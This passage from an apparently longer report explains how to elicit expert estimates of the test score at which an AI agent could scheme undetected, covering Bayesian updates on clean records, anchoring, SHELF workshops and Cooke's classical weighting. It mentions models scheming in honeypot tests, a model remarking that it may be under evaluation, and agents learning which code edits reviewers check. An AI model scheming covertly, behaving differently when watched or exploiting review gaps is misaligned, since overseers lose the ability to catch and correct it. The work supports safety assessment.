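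There are good reasons to think d is small. Even a capable model may have no inclination to scheme. It may never have worked in a setting like the one in the question. And if it did scheme, it may have gone undetected, since a model counts as capable enough only if it can get away with scheming. If there is a 30% chance that a capable model would be inclined to scheme, a 50% chance that it would then have had a suitable opportunity, and a 40% chance that somebody would have noticed and reported the result, then d is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. At that value, the record provides almost no evidence about ability.

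Frequent attempts would raise d. An agent with a 50% chance of being caught on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of being caught at least once in ten independent attempts. Developers can also test capability separately from inclination by telling a model to attempt sabotage in a simulated company. If it fails almost every time, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a year of ordinary use with no detected sabotage, provided that the simulation is realistic and the model was really trying.

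The formula also assumes that a model below the threshold would never be seen scheming. This is reasonable if the model is too unaware of its situation to try. But a model slightly below the threshold might try and fail, and clumsy schemers are easier to catch. Let e be the probability that a model that isn't capable enough would have schemed and been seen. The updated probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − e))

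If e is also 0.40, the probability stays at 30%. If e is 0.60, it rises to 39%, because a clean record is then more likely from a skilled schemer than from a clumsy one. If an expert treats a clean record as obviously reassuring, the interviewer should ask what record they would expect from a clumsy schemer.

The organisers must also check that the record is clean, because by late 2026 they can't assume it is. Gemini models schemed in the realistic honeypot tests described in the first section, though only under certain prompts, so the organisers can say only that those tests found no unprompted scheming. Apollo Research had difficulty with Claude 4.6, which often remarked that it might be under evaluation, and this is a reason to give a clean test result a low d.

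Incident reports need careful reading for the same reason. A model that gets around a restriction to finish its assigned task has misbehaved, but this is scheming only if it was covertly pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. If a model has schemed reliably and successfully in a setting like the one in the question, T is at or below its score and the formula is unnecessary. If overseers caught the model at once, the incident shows that it was inclined to scheme, and its failure is some evidence that its score is below T.

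A clean record should also change the rest of the threshold distribution. Suppose an invented expert gives a 30% chance that a score of 58 is enough, 50% for 68 and 75% for 79. A model that scores 58 then builds up a clean record, with d = 0.40. For any score s above 58, the new probability is

(F(s) − pd) / (1 − pd)

At 68 this is (0.50 − 0.12) / 0.88, or 43%. The evidence therefore justifies raising the expert's median by about three points, from 68 to about 71.

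When the next model scores 68, this expert should give a 43% chance that it is capable enough. An anchored expert might repeat the 30% given for the previous model. To justify that from the clean record alone, d would have to be about 0.95, meaning the expert was almost certain that a capable model would have schemed and been seen.

The formula is only for experts whose p doesn't account for the clean record. Most experts will have accounted for it already, so applying the formula to their answers would count the same evidence twice.

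### Countermeasures

Warning people about anchoring does very little. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, participants read an explanation of anchoring and a request to resist it, and the effect still appeared on 14 of 18 questions. The study's scores for individual susceptibility were also unreliable, so organisers can't use them to pick experts who resist anchoring. Incentives made little difference in the metastudy. Bojke and colleagues report mixed results for longer training. A course for petroleum engineering students reduced overconfidence but not anchoring, while interactive training for members of the public reduced anchoring on standard test questions.

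Asking experts for their estimates before showing them current scores prevents the organisers' materials from setting the starting point. It doesn't make experts forget scores they already know, or stop them from moving towards scores they see afterwards. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people gave an estimate, saw an anchor and then gave a final estimate. They changed their answers by 21.4% of the initial value on average, and by more when the anchor was higher than their estimate. Except with the most distant anchors, they ended up roughly halfway between their first estimate and the anchor. By that pattern, an expert with a median of 68 who then saw a score of 85 would finish at about 76. The main benefit of asking first is that the organisers have the original answer on record and can ask for a reason for any change.

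**Asking for the extremes first.** Bojke and colleagues find consistent evidence that people are less overconfident when asked separately for the lowest value, the highest value and the median than when asked for one interval. Epidemiologists and ecologists gave wider ranges when they were also asked how likely their range was to contain the true value. SaferAI's four questions follow this pattern, and SHELF also starts with the limits. Most of this evidence concerns intervals that are too narrow, so it doesn't show that asking for the extremes first keeps an outside number from anchoring the median. It still seems well worth doing for T, because naming the lowest plausible threshold makes an expert think about how a weaker model could succeed.

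If the organisers ask about several scores or tasks, half the experts can work upward and half downward. The evidence for doing this is what the Cybench participants said about their own answers, since the pilot had no group that saw the tasks in another order. Working downward may also anchor the answers, but comparing the two groups would show how much the order matters.

**Splitting the panel between two anchors.** This doesn't stop anyone from anchoring, but it makes the effect measurable and lets much of it cancel out. Suppose half the panel first says whether T is above or below 50, and the other half does the same with 90. The groups' average medians are 62 and 76. If each answer is a weighted average of the expert's own view and the anchor, the weight on the anchor is

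w = (76 − 62) / (90 − 50) = 0.35

Removing the anchor from the low group's answer gives (62 − 0.35 × 50) / 0.65, or about 68.5, and the high group's answer gives the same figure. The plain average of the two groups' answers is 69, which is close because the anchors lie at similar distances on either side of the experts' own view. If both anchors were too high, the average would be too high as well.

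*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, has a useful template for such a test. It presents the same high and low numbers either as the output of a random number generator or as figures from a reliable source. Comparing the results would help separate the effect of seeing a number from the effect of trusting its source. The organisers would need about 24 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.825 standard deviations. A panel of eight on T is far too small for this, so it would be better to run the test beforehand on a larger group of researchers.

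The question can describe abilities instead of naming a model or a score. For example, it can describe an agent that works out from the logs which edits the engineer reads. The item-by-item form from the previous section does something similar. Describing abilities is probably the best way to make experts think about what scheming takes, but it seems nobody has directly tested whether it reduces anchoring. Somebody must eventually translate the abilities into a score, and may anchor on current models while doing so. That person should work from the test items and should not have seen the experts' other answers.

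The form can supply an anchor. Bojke and colleagues advise against preset values that experts then adjust, which rules out a slider that starts at 50. Ready-made answer bands can also skew answers. In one effect that Klein and colleagues replicated, people reported watching more television when the answer options covered longer viewing times. A blank box avoids both problems. Practice questions should be about another subject, so that experts don't see an invented threshold for scheming before the real question.

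For a small panel, it is probably best to ask about abilities first, then ask for the extremes and the median, and show current scores only after everyone has written down an answer.

### Checking for anchoring afterwards

If the organisers have answers from before and after they showed the scores, they can work out how much evidence each change would need. Let p′ be the probability after the expert learns of a model's score and clean record. Rearranging the first update formula gives

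d = (p − p′) / (p(1 − p′))

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that a score of 58 is enough, then learns that a widely used model scores 58 and lowers the figure to 5%. That drop implies a d of 0.25 / (0.30 × 0.95), or about 0.88. If the expert separately puts d at 0.20, the record justifies lowering the figure only to about 26%. The expert may have another good reason for the remaining 21-point drop, but should be able to write it down.

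When experts already know the scores, the organisers can ask which model each expert had in mind and compare the expert's median with that model's score. A median a few points above the score may be anchored if the expert doesn't explain in writing what the extra points would add. This isn't proof of anchoring, because the absence of observed scheming by that model is also a reason to move some probability above its score.

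Comparing answers to two forms of the question is less conclusive. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the truth, and asked a second group for the odds on those values. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. An expert whose quantiles imply a 10% chance that today's best score is enough might therefore say 25% when asked about that score directly. Neither method was accurate: events the first group put at 10% happened 24% of the time, and events the second group put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. A gap in this direction is normal, and the expert should look at both answers before choosing one.

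A receding threshold can be observed only over time, so the organisers should ask experts for commitments in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a study that did this for a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Its 77 forecasters recorded beforehand how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. Experts on T could likewise record what threshold they would give if a model ten points better than today's best went a year without anyone catching it scheming. When such a model arrives, the organisers can compare the experts' new threshold with the one they recorded.

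## Running a SHELF workshop

Once the organisers have a precise question and a plan for when to reveal current scores, they can bring the experts together. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of documents, forms and software for running such a meeting. Each expert first gives a distribution alone, then the group discusses the differences and agrees on one. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five protocols for health-care decisions and suggests SHELF for cases where evidence is scarce, because experts can draw on each other's knowledge. Evidence about T is scarce, but experience with SHELF comes from medicine and other fields, so the panel and scores below are invented.

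### Choosing the panel

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts, because a larger group usually lengthens the discussion without adding much knowledge. For T, the panel should include evaluation researchers, who know what a score on Test A means, and people who study deception in models. It should also include security and oversight staff, who know how engineers really review edits, which may differ from the written policy. The panel also needs a sceptic, such as someone who doubts that the test measures anything a schemer would need.

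O'Hagan advises against inviting people who hold their opinions too firmly, and suggests asking them for a written submission instead. A sceptic can still take part if they are willing to listen and change their answer. Inviting someone who will defer to another member is also unwise, so the head of a safety team and a junior researcher from the same team shouldn't both be there.

Reputation is a poor guide to who will judge accurately. Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict measurements such as starfish numbers and water quality on the Great Barrier Reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had an important correlation with accuracy, and the most accurate people were not those their peers had recommended. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished. For a panel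 on T, a wide range of knowledge is therefore probably more useful than a few famous names.

The people who know Test A best may work for the company whose model is being assessed, and that company would benefit from a high threshold. An outside researcher whose funding depends on concern about scheming has the opposite interest. SHELF has a form for recording such conflicts, but recording them doesn't remove the bias. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes lessons from over 30 SHELF sessions at the drug company GSK. Without careful guidance, GSK's experts sometimes gave the treatment effect they hoped to see instead of the one they expected. GSK tries to include some people from outside the project, and its facilitators press everyone for scientific reasons. A sensible panel for T would draw at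 least half its members from outside the developer.

Two more people run the meeting. The facilitator leads it, and a recorder takes notes and operates the software.

### Evidence and training

Before the workshop, the organisers put the most relevant evidence into a single dossier. The experts read a draft and send in anything missing. This helps stop them relying on whatever comes to mind most easily, such as a striking sabotage test that one of them ran last month. For T, the dossier should contain the full scenario, sample items from both tests, results from simulated sabotage, known incidents and the main criticisms of the evidence.

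In an ordinary SHELF workshop, the experts review all the evidence before they answer. To limit anchoring, a workshop on T should put the scores of current models in a separate part of the dossier. The facilitator should hand out this part after the experts have written down their first answers but before they see each other's.

Most experts also need training in probability. O'Hagan ran a one-day workshop in 2014 for a UK government project on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in 2035. Training, a practice question and the dossier took up the morning, and work on the real question began at 14:15. Written instructions are a poor substitute for training in person. O'Hagan recalls that the European Food Safety Authority once emailed detailed instructions to a panel, and it was clear from the answers that the experts had either not read them or not fully understood them.

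Dallow and colleagues found that some experts misunderstood quartiles so badly that their distributions were U-shaped. Others assumed that a distribution had to be bell-shaped. Many confused doubt about a drug's true effect with chance variation in a trial's results, so the trainers told them to imagine a trial of infinite size. Experts estimating T can similarly imagine an unlimited number of identical deployments at every score. The results would reveal T exactly, and the expert's distribution describes what those results might be.

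The practice question should be on a subject that nobody in the room is an expert in. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) suggests medal counts at future sporting events or the proportion of uninsured drivers in different American states. If the answer is already known, the facilitator can reveal it afterwards. Experts shouldn't be discouraged if the answer is below their lower quartile or above their upper quartile, since this happens to a well-calibrated expert half the time.

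### One expert's answers

All the experts must agree on the definition of T before anyone gives a number. They then work alone. Expert A, an evaluation researcher, considers the earlier data-poisoning question, with the score on Test D fixed at 60.

| Step | Expert A's answer (invented) | How the facilitator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible limits | 30 and 98 | If someone reported that T was 28, would you assume that they had made a mistake? |
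| Median | 70 | Is T equally likely to be below 70 and above it? |
| Lower quartile | 60 | If T is below 70, is it equally likely to be below 60 and between 60 and 70? |
| Upper quartile | 80 | If T is above 70, is it equally likely to be between 70 and 80 and above 80? |

If Expert A can think of a way for T to be 28, the lower limit should come down. The facilitator also tells the panel the lowest and highest limits anyone has given and lets everyone reconsider their own.

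Starting with the limits reduces overconfidence, as the previous section explained. It also reduces anchoring, because the two limits pull the expert's choice of median in opposite directions and their effects should roughly cancel out. Hicks and colleagues' summary of SHELF puts the quartiles before the median, but O'Hagan's order seems easier because each quartile then divides a range the expert has already defined.

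Experts in a SHELF workshop don't give a 95% range, because people are bad at judging one. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi journey to Heathrow Airport might take. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a time they were 95% confident of beating or one they were "almost sure" of beating. This was one small sample, but the result is a good reason to treat the limits of 30 and 98 as rough. The software fits the curve to the median and quartiles, and uses the limits only if the curve needs fixed ends.

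The quartiles of a normal curve lie 0.6745 standard deviations from the median. Expert A's are ten points away, so the standard deviation is

10 / 0.6745 ≈ 14.8

A score of 50 is 20 points below the median, or about 1.35 standard deviations. The curve therefore gives

F(50) = Φ(−1.35) ≈ 0.09

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point.

Expert A never gave the 9% figure, which comes partly from the bell shape, so the facilitator has to ask about it: "Your answers imply about a 9% chance that an agent scoring 50 is capable enough. Does that seem right?" Suppose Expert A says 15% would be closer, because an agent might find the review schedule in its instructions. Keeping the lower quartile at 60 would then leave only 10% for scores between 50 and 60. Expert A might accept this, or might move the lower quartile to 57, in which case a curve with a wider lower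 half would give about 15% at a score of 50. In the rest of the example, Expert A is happy with 9%.

The normal curve also puts about 2% of the probability above 100, where the test has no scores. If this is only a side effect of the curve, the software can cut the curve off at 100 and scale up the rest, which barely changes F(50). Another option is a beta distribution confined to the range from 0 to 100, which fits Expert A's three answers nearly as well and gives an F(50) of about 10%. But if Expert A thinks that perhaps no score would be enough, the facilitator should ask for that probability separately, as described earlier. If that probability were 15%, the overall median would rise from 70 to about 73.

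### Placing chips in bins

Some experts find it easier to build a histogram. The facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert places chips in them to show how likely T is to fall in each. With 20 chips, each is worth 5%. Expert A might place them like this, using seven bins:

| Test A score (invented) | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 70–80 | 80–90 | 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
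| Chips | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

This gives the same median and quartiles as before, and a 10% chance that a score of 50 is enough.

Dallow and colleagues prefer chips because their experts understood them better than quartiles. O'Hagan warns that people tend to spread chips too evenly across the bins and to arrange them into a pleasing shape. The choice of bins can also affect the answer. In one of O'Hagan's experiments, people gave probabilities for how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. On average, they gave fewer than 60 medals a probability of 7.7% when it was a single category and 10.4% when O'Hagan split that category in two, though the sample was small.

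For T, the low scores matter most to a developer that wants early warning. Expert A placed only two chips below 50, and could easily place a third if that range were divided into more bins. Quartiles are therefore the better choice for the main answer, with chips for anyone who still struggles with quartiles after the training.

### From five curves to one

When everyone is satisfied with their own answers, the facilitator shows all the fitted curves together. The invented panel has five members:

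| Expert (invented) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance that a score of 50 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, evaluation researcher | 60 | 70 | 80 | 9% |
| B, security engineer | 45 | 55 | 65 | 37% |
| C, deception researcher | 65 | 75 | 85 | 5% |
| D, code review manager | 50 | 62 | 74 | 25% |
| E, sceptic about the test | 78 | 85 | 92 | Under 0.1% |

The facilitator asks the experts to explain their answers, citing the dossier where possible, and starts with the experts whose answers are furthest apart. B thinks that an agent with notes from earlier sessions would soon learn which edits the engineer reads. D replies that software picks those edits at random, so there is no pattern to learn, which weakens B's case for a low threshold. E argues that a model can answer questions about its own nature without being able to use that knowledge during a task. C accepts this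 for some of the questions but points to others that require the model to act.

The facilitator brings in the quieter experts and stops the discussion when people begin to repeat themselves, since an argument doesn't become twice as strong when a second person makes it. The recorder writes down the main points, and the experts confirm that the summary is fair.

Even after a good discussion, the five experts will still disagree. The facilitator therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe about T after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion. The observer would see some merit in every view but give more weight to the better arguments.

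For this stage, O'Hagan recommends naming three scores and asking for the observer's probability that T is at or below each. Naming scores earlier could have anchored the experts, but by now they have heard many numbers. Changing the form of the question also stops them from haggling over a compromise between their medians. The facilitator chooses scores likely to get answers of about 20–30%, 40% or 60%, and 70–80%, and avoids 50% because it is too easy an answer.

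Suppose the panel agrees on a 20% chance that a score of 55 is enough for an AI to scheme, 40% for 67 and 72% for 80. A normal curve with a median of about 70 and a standard deviation of about 17.5 gives 19%, 42% and 71%. The match isn't exact because a normal curve has only two adjustable numbers and the panel gave three. Under this curve, the chance that a score of 50 is enough is about 12%, or 13% once the curve is cut off at 100. The experts check these figures and can change their answers or try another type of curve. In O'Hagan's workshop, the panel rejected the first curve because its symmetry didn't match their judgement.

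The final curve is the panel's shared judgement of what a reasonable outsider would believe after hearing this discussion. Dallow and colleagues stress that no expert has to adopt it as their own view. It differs from an average because the panel can give a weak argument little weight. It also does not measure T directly, and if all five experts misunderstand what Test A measures, the imagined outsider will too.

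### Objections and evidence

The most obvious danger is that one confident person, or two who agree, will decide the result. SHELF's protections against this are careful selection of experts, private first answers and the facilitator's control of the discussion. These should help, but experts in a small field know each other's reputations, so a famous researcher's opinion will still carry more weight than a stranger's.

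A group can also become too certain because it is trying to agree. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may produce artificially narrow distributions. O'Hagan checks for this by comparing the group's curve with the range of the individual answers. Suppose the panel had settled on a median of 70 with quartiles of 65 and 75. Its curve would give only a 0.3% chance that a score of 50 is enough, whereas the average of the five individual curves gives 15%. The facilitator should then ask which argument ruled out the low thresholds that B and D considered plausible. If nobody can name one, the narrow curve isn't justified. The software described in SHELF's *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* can plot the observer's curve beside the individual curves and their average.

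The evidence that discussion helps is fairly good, though it comes mostly from the IDEA protocol, which doesn't require experts to agree. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 44 people revised at least one best estimate after exchanging comments by email, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, reports a similar improvement in a four-year forecasting tournament on world events, where participants also became more confident. Neither study had a group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from answering a second time.

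It is less clear whether the experts should then agree on a single answer. Hanea and colleagues advise against seeking consensus, because nobody can check or reproduce how a group weighs its members' opinions. They prefer anonymous second estimates, which the analyst combines with a formula. O'Hagan objects that the formula's result doesn't represent anybody's beliefs, whereas a SHELF distribution at least represents those of an imaginary observer. This point is philosophically reasonable, but it doesn't show that SHELF is more accurate.

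*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) tested SHELF against a plain average and performance weighting on ten questions about motor neurone disease whose answers were known. SHELF beat both on two of three scores, while performance weighting gave the most accurate medians. SHELF's distributions also tended to be the narrowest, which may mean the experts had learned something or had become overconfident. The study had only three experts, who had already answered the same questions alone. One expert's answers had been far from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people, perhaps because the scale was unfamiliar, and the discussion brought them closer. Much of SHELF's advantage may therefore have come from clearing up a misunderstanding.

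For T, the best compromise is probably to add a step from IDEA. After the discussion, each expert privately writes down a second distribution before the panel considers what an impartial observer would believe. If these private distributions are still far apart, the facilitator will know that a narrow group curve doesn't reflect what the experts believe.

SHELF also depends heavily on the facilitator. SHELF's website says that an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent session by following the documents carefully, but O'Hagan's article calls for someone with expertise in elicitation. Even expert facilitators make mistakes. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave an outcome a probability of 20%, although four of the five experts had individually given it at least 25%. O'Hagan questioned this and the group had its reasons, but the written record omits both his question and their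 reasons. A first workshop on T will be harder than most, so it needs an experienced facilitator with no stake in the result.

A workshop takes a lot of expert time. The 2014 workshop took five experts a full day and produced three distributions, and a panel on T needs one for each threat model. O'Hagan's project covered its extra scenarios with a questionnaire sent to the same experts a few days later. That could work for T too, since the experts would already know the method and the evidence.

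If the company uses several oversight settings at once, the organisers also need to know how the thresholds are related. In SHELF, experts judge how likely it is that two quantities are both above their medians or both below. An answer of 50% suggests that the two thresholds are independent, while 75% implies a correlation of about 0.7 under the model SHELF uses.

### Recording dissent

The workshop report should include every expert's original answers and reasons alongside the group's curve. SHELF replaces names with letters in this part of the record so that readers can't see who said what. On a small panel, a reason such as "the reviewers pick edits at random" may still reveal who gave it, and the organisers should warn the experts about this beforehand. Each expert should also be able to add a short statement if their view remains very different from the group's curve.

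O'Hagan reports that experts have always managed to agree once they take the observer's point of view. But at GSK, Dallow and colleagues found that some experts couldn't put their own beliefs aside and others had valid reasons to disagree.

The facilitator should first check whether the experts are answering the same question. In one GSK session, the panel split into three camps over how well patients would respond to the standard treatment. Some experts were thinking of patients who had never been treated, and others of patients for whom that treatment had already failed. The panel agreed once the facilitator clarified which patients the trial would include. Experts estimating T could split in the same way if only some of them assume the agent can keep notes.

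When the experts understand the question and still disagree about an important fact, the facilitator should not force them to agree. Another GSK panel was estimating how many patients on a placebo would have flare-ups of a rare disease. One doctor expected colleagues to cut patients' medication temporarily so that the patients would have enough flare-ups to qualify for the trial. These patients would then be fairly stable during the trial. Another doctor expected colleagues to follow the spirit of the rules. The panel produced two distributions, one based on the second doctor's view and one on everyone else's. The company calculated the trial's chance of success under each, and rewrote the entry rules to make these medication cuts less likely.

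The invented panel on T might split over E's argument that high scores on Test A don't carry over to real tasks. The average of the other four curves gives a 19% chance that a score of 50 is enough to scheme, while E's curve gives almost none. A single curve would hide the reason for this gap, but two curves show the developer that it needs to find out whether models that do well on Test A also use what they know when they attempt sabotage.

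## Weighting experts with the classical model

In a SHELF workshop, the panel decides whose judgement deserves more weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, replaces that decision with a test. The experts answer both the target question and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions and gives the better scorers more weight on the target question.

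Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call the aim of the classical model "rational consensus". The experts don't have to agree with each other, but everyone accepts the method before seeing its result. Anyone who rejects the result afterwards has to name a scientific principle that the method violates.

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and for T. Unlike SHELF, Cooke's method asks for extreme quantiles, and it measures how well each expert judges them.

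### The calibration score

The three quantiles create four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, then over many seeds 5% of the true values will fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% quantile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above that. The expected shares are

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

This example uses ten invented seeds, all percentages, with true values of 25, 35, 38, 41, 45, 51, 60, 65, 68 and 80. To keep the arithmetic short, Expert X answers 30, 50 and 70 for every seed, and Expert Y answers 42, 52 and 62.

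| Where the true value fell | Expected in ten seeds | Expert X | Expert Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Both experts' medians miss the true value by about 14 points on average. But seven of the ten true values fall outside Y's 90% intervals, when only about one should.

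The analyst measures the gap between the observed shares s and the expected shares p with a quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For X it is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.044

and for Y it is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 1.057

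The analyst then multiplies by 2N, where N is the number of seeds, which gives 0.89 for X and 21.1 for Y. For an expert whose probabilities are right, and with independent seeds, this figure roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a figure at least as large:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

X scores 0.83. Y scores 0.0001, which means a well-calibrated expert would do as badly as Y on about one in 10,000 sets of seed questions.

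X's 0.83 is the best possible score on ten seeds, because a score of 1 would require 5% of the true values, or half a value, to fall below the 5% quantile. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a score of 1 takes at least 20 seeds. They also show that the chi-square approximation is poor with only ten, and they warn against reading much into differences between decent scores. If one more true value had fallen below X's 5% quantile instead of above the median, X's score would have dropped to 0.31.

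### The information score and the weight

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the analyst also scores how concentrated the answers are. For one seed, the information score is

J = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole range that interval i covers. On a range from 0 to 100, X's intervals cover 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 of it, which gives 0.55. Y's cover 0.42, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.38, which gives 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over all the seeds.

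Narrow intervals usually raise the score, but an uneven distribution can raise it too. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores about as well as one who answers 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

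w ∝ C × J if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Before any cut-off, X's product is 0.46 and Y's is 0.0001, so X gets 99.98% of the weight and Y 0.02%. Y's information score is twice X's, but it would have to be about 4,600 to make up for Y's poor calibration. In Hanea and Nane's simulations of whole-number answers between 0 and 100, the information score never exceeded 3.5.

Now suppose X gives a 10% chance that a score of 50 on Test A is enough to scheme, and Y gives 50%. With equal weights, the panel's answer is 30%. With performance weights, it is 10%, and Y's estimate has no effect.

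To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn. Each cut-off produces a weighted average, which the analyst scores on the seeds as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off whose average has the highest product of scores. The cut-off also discourages gaming, since with enough seeds, experts can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe.

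One limitation of the classical model is that an expert who knows little and admits it can have a lot of influence. In the example, X gave the same answer to every question, which shows no knowledge of any particular seed, and still got nearly all the weight. A more knowledgeable expert would get more weight than X. If a third expert, Z, had the same counts as X but intervals only ten points wide, Z's information score would be about 1.76, and Z would get 76% of the weight and X 24%.

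Analysts often recalculate the information score for each question, so that experts get less weight where they are less sure. This doesn't work well for T, because an expert who puts more than 5% of the probability above the top of the scale has no 95% quantile to score. Using a single set of weights from the seed questions avoids the problem.

### A panel on the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a real case in which nobody could observe the target, as with T. Researchers wanted to know how much damage invasive species brought by ships had done to the Great Lakes, so nine experts estimated what fishing and other activities would have been worth if those species had never arrived. For the 13 seeds, the experts estimated the actual figures for 2006, which US agencies published after the interviews.

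The experts' calibration scores ranged from about 0.000000002 to 0.45. Two experts got all the weight, one 65% and the other 35%. On the seed questions, the performance-weighted average had a calibration score of 0.93 and the equal-weighted average had 0.044. The two averages gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the 90% intervals were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

Poor calibration is common among experts. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with about 320 experts in all. Only 87 of them had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001, as badly as Expert Y.

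### The validation record

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used the same 33 studies to test whether performance weights beat equal weights. They first scored the weighted averages in-sample, on the same seeds that had produced the weights. Performance weights did better in all but one study, and their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights.

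That comparison favours performance weights, because the analyst fitted them to the same answers. Colson and Cooke therefore also calculated weights from 80% of the seeds and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. But their typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

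The remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. Out of sample, the performance-weighted averages carried about twice as much information as the equal-weight averages, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. This may be a good trade for an estimate of fishery losses, but it is more doubtful for T, because a developer needs to know how likely a low threshold is, and a distribution that is too narrow will understate that probability.

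Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If the coin lands heads and tails equally often, both experts deserve the same weight and their average is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The weighted average then gives tails only a 32% chance, and it is tested on the tail that was removed. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse.

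The objection is sound, but their own test has limits too. With ten seed questions, each split leaves only two for testing. They also judge the weights by the same scores that define them, a criticism that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes of Cooke and Goossens' earlier comparison of 45 studies. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues' exhaustive test on 62 studies includes a result that avoids this circularity. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of predictions.

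*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, applied the classical model to the 58 people who had made predictions about the Great Barrier Reef under the IDEA protocol. Across eight groups, the median combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with performance weights and an optimised cut-off. The gain again came from the information score, since median calibration was the same. The researchers conclude that performance weights can help, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

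### How much ten seeds can show

According to Hanea and colleagues, opponents of performance weights argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than almost any panel could collect.

Williams and colleagues' own study of motor neurone disease shows how much the weights can depend on the choice of seed questions. With all ten seeds, one expert, whose answers differed from the others' on the four questions about numbers per 100,000 people, got no weight, and the other two got 52% and 48%. Without those four seeds, the same expert would have had the largest weight, 45%, and the others 26% and 29%. The expert may have lost that weight just because the unit was unfamiliar.

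The score also assumes that the seeds are independent, but they can share a cause. If a new training technique makes every model in a set of seeds better than anyone expected, the true values will all be high. The chi-square test then counts one surprise as many separate mistakes. Calleo (2026) simulated dependent seeds in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that up to 68% of well-calibrated experts fell below a calibration score of 0.05, when only about 5% should have.

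Calleo corrects for this by estimating how many independent seeds would carry the same information. In three studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding seeds of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent seeds.

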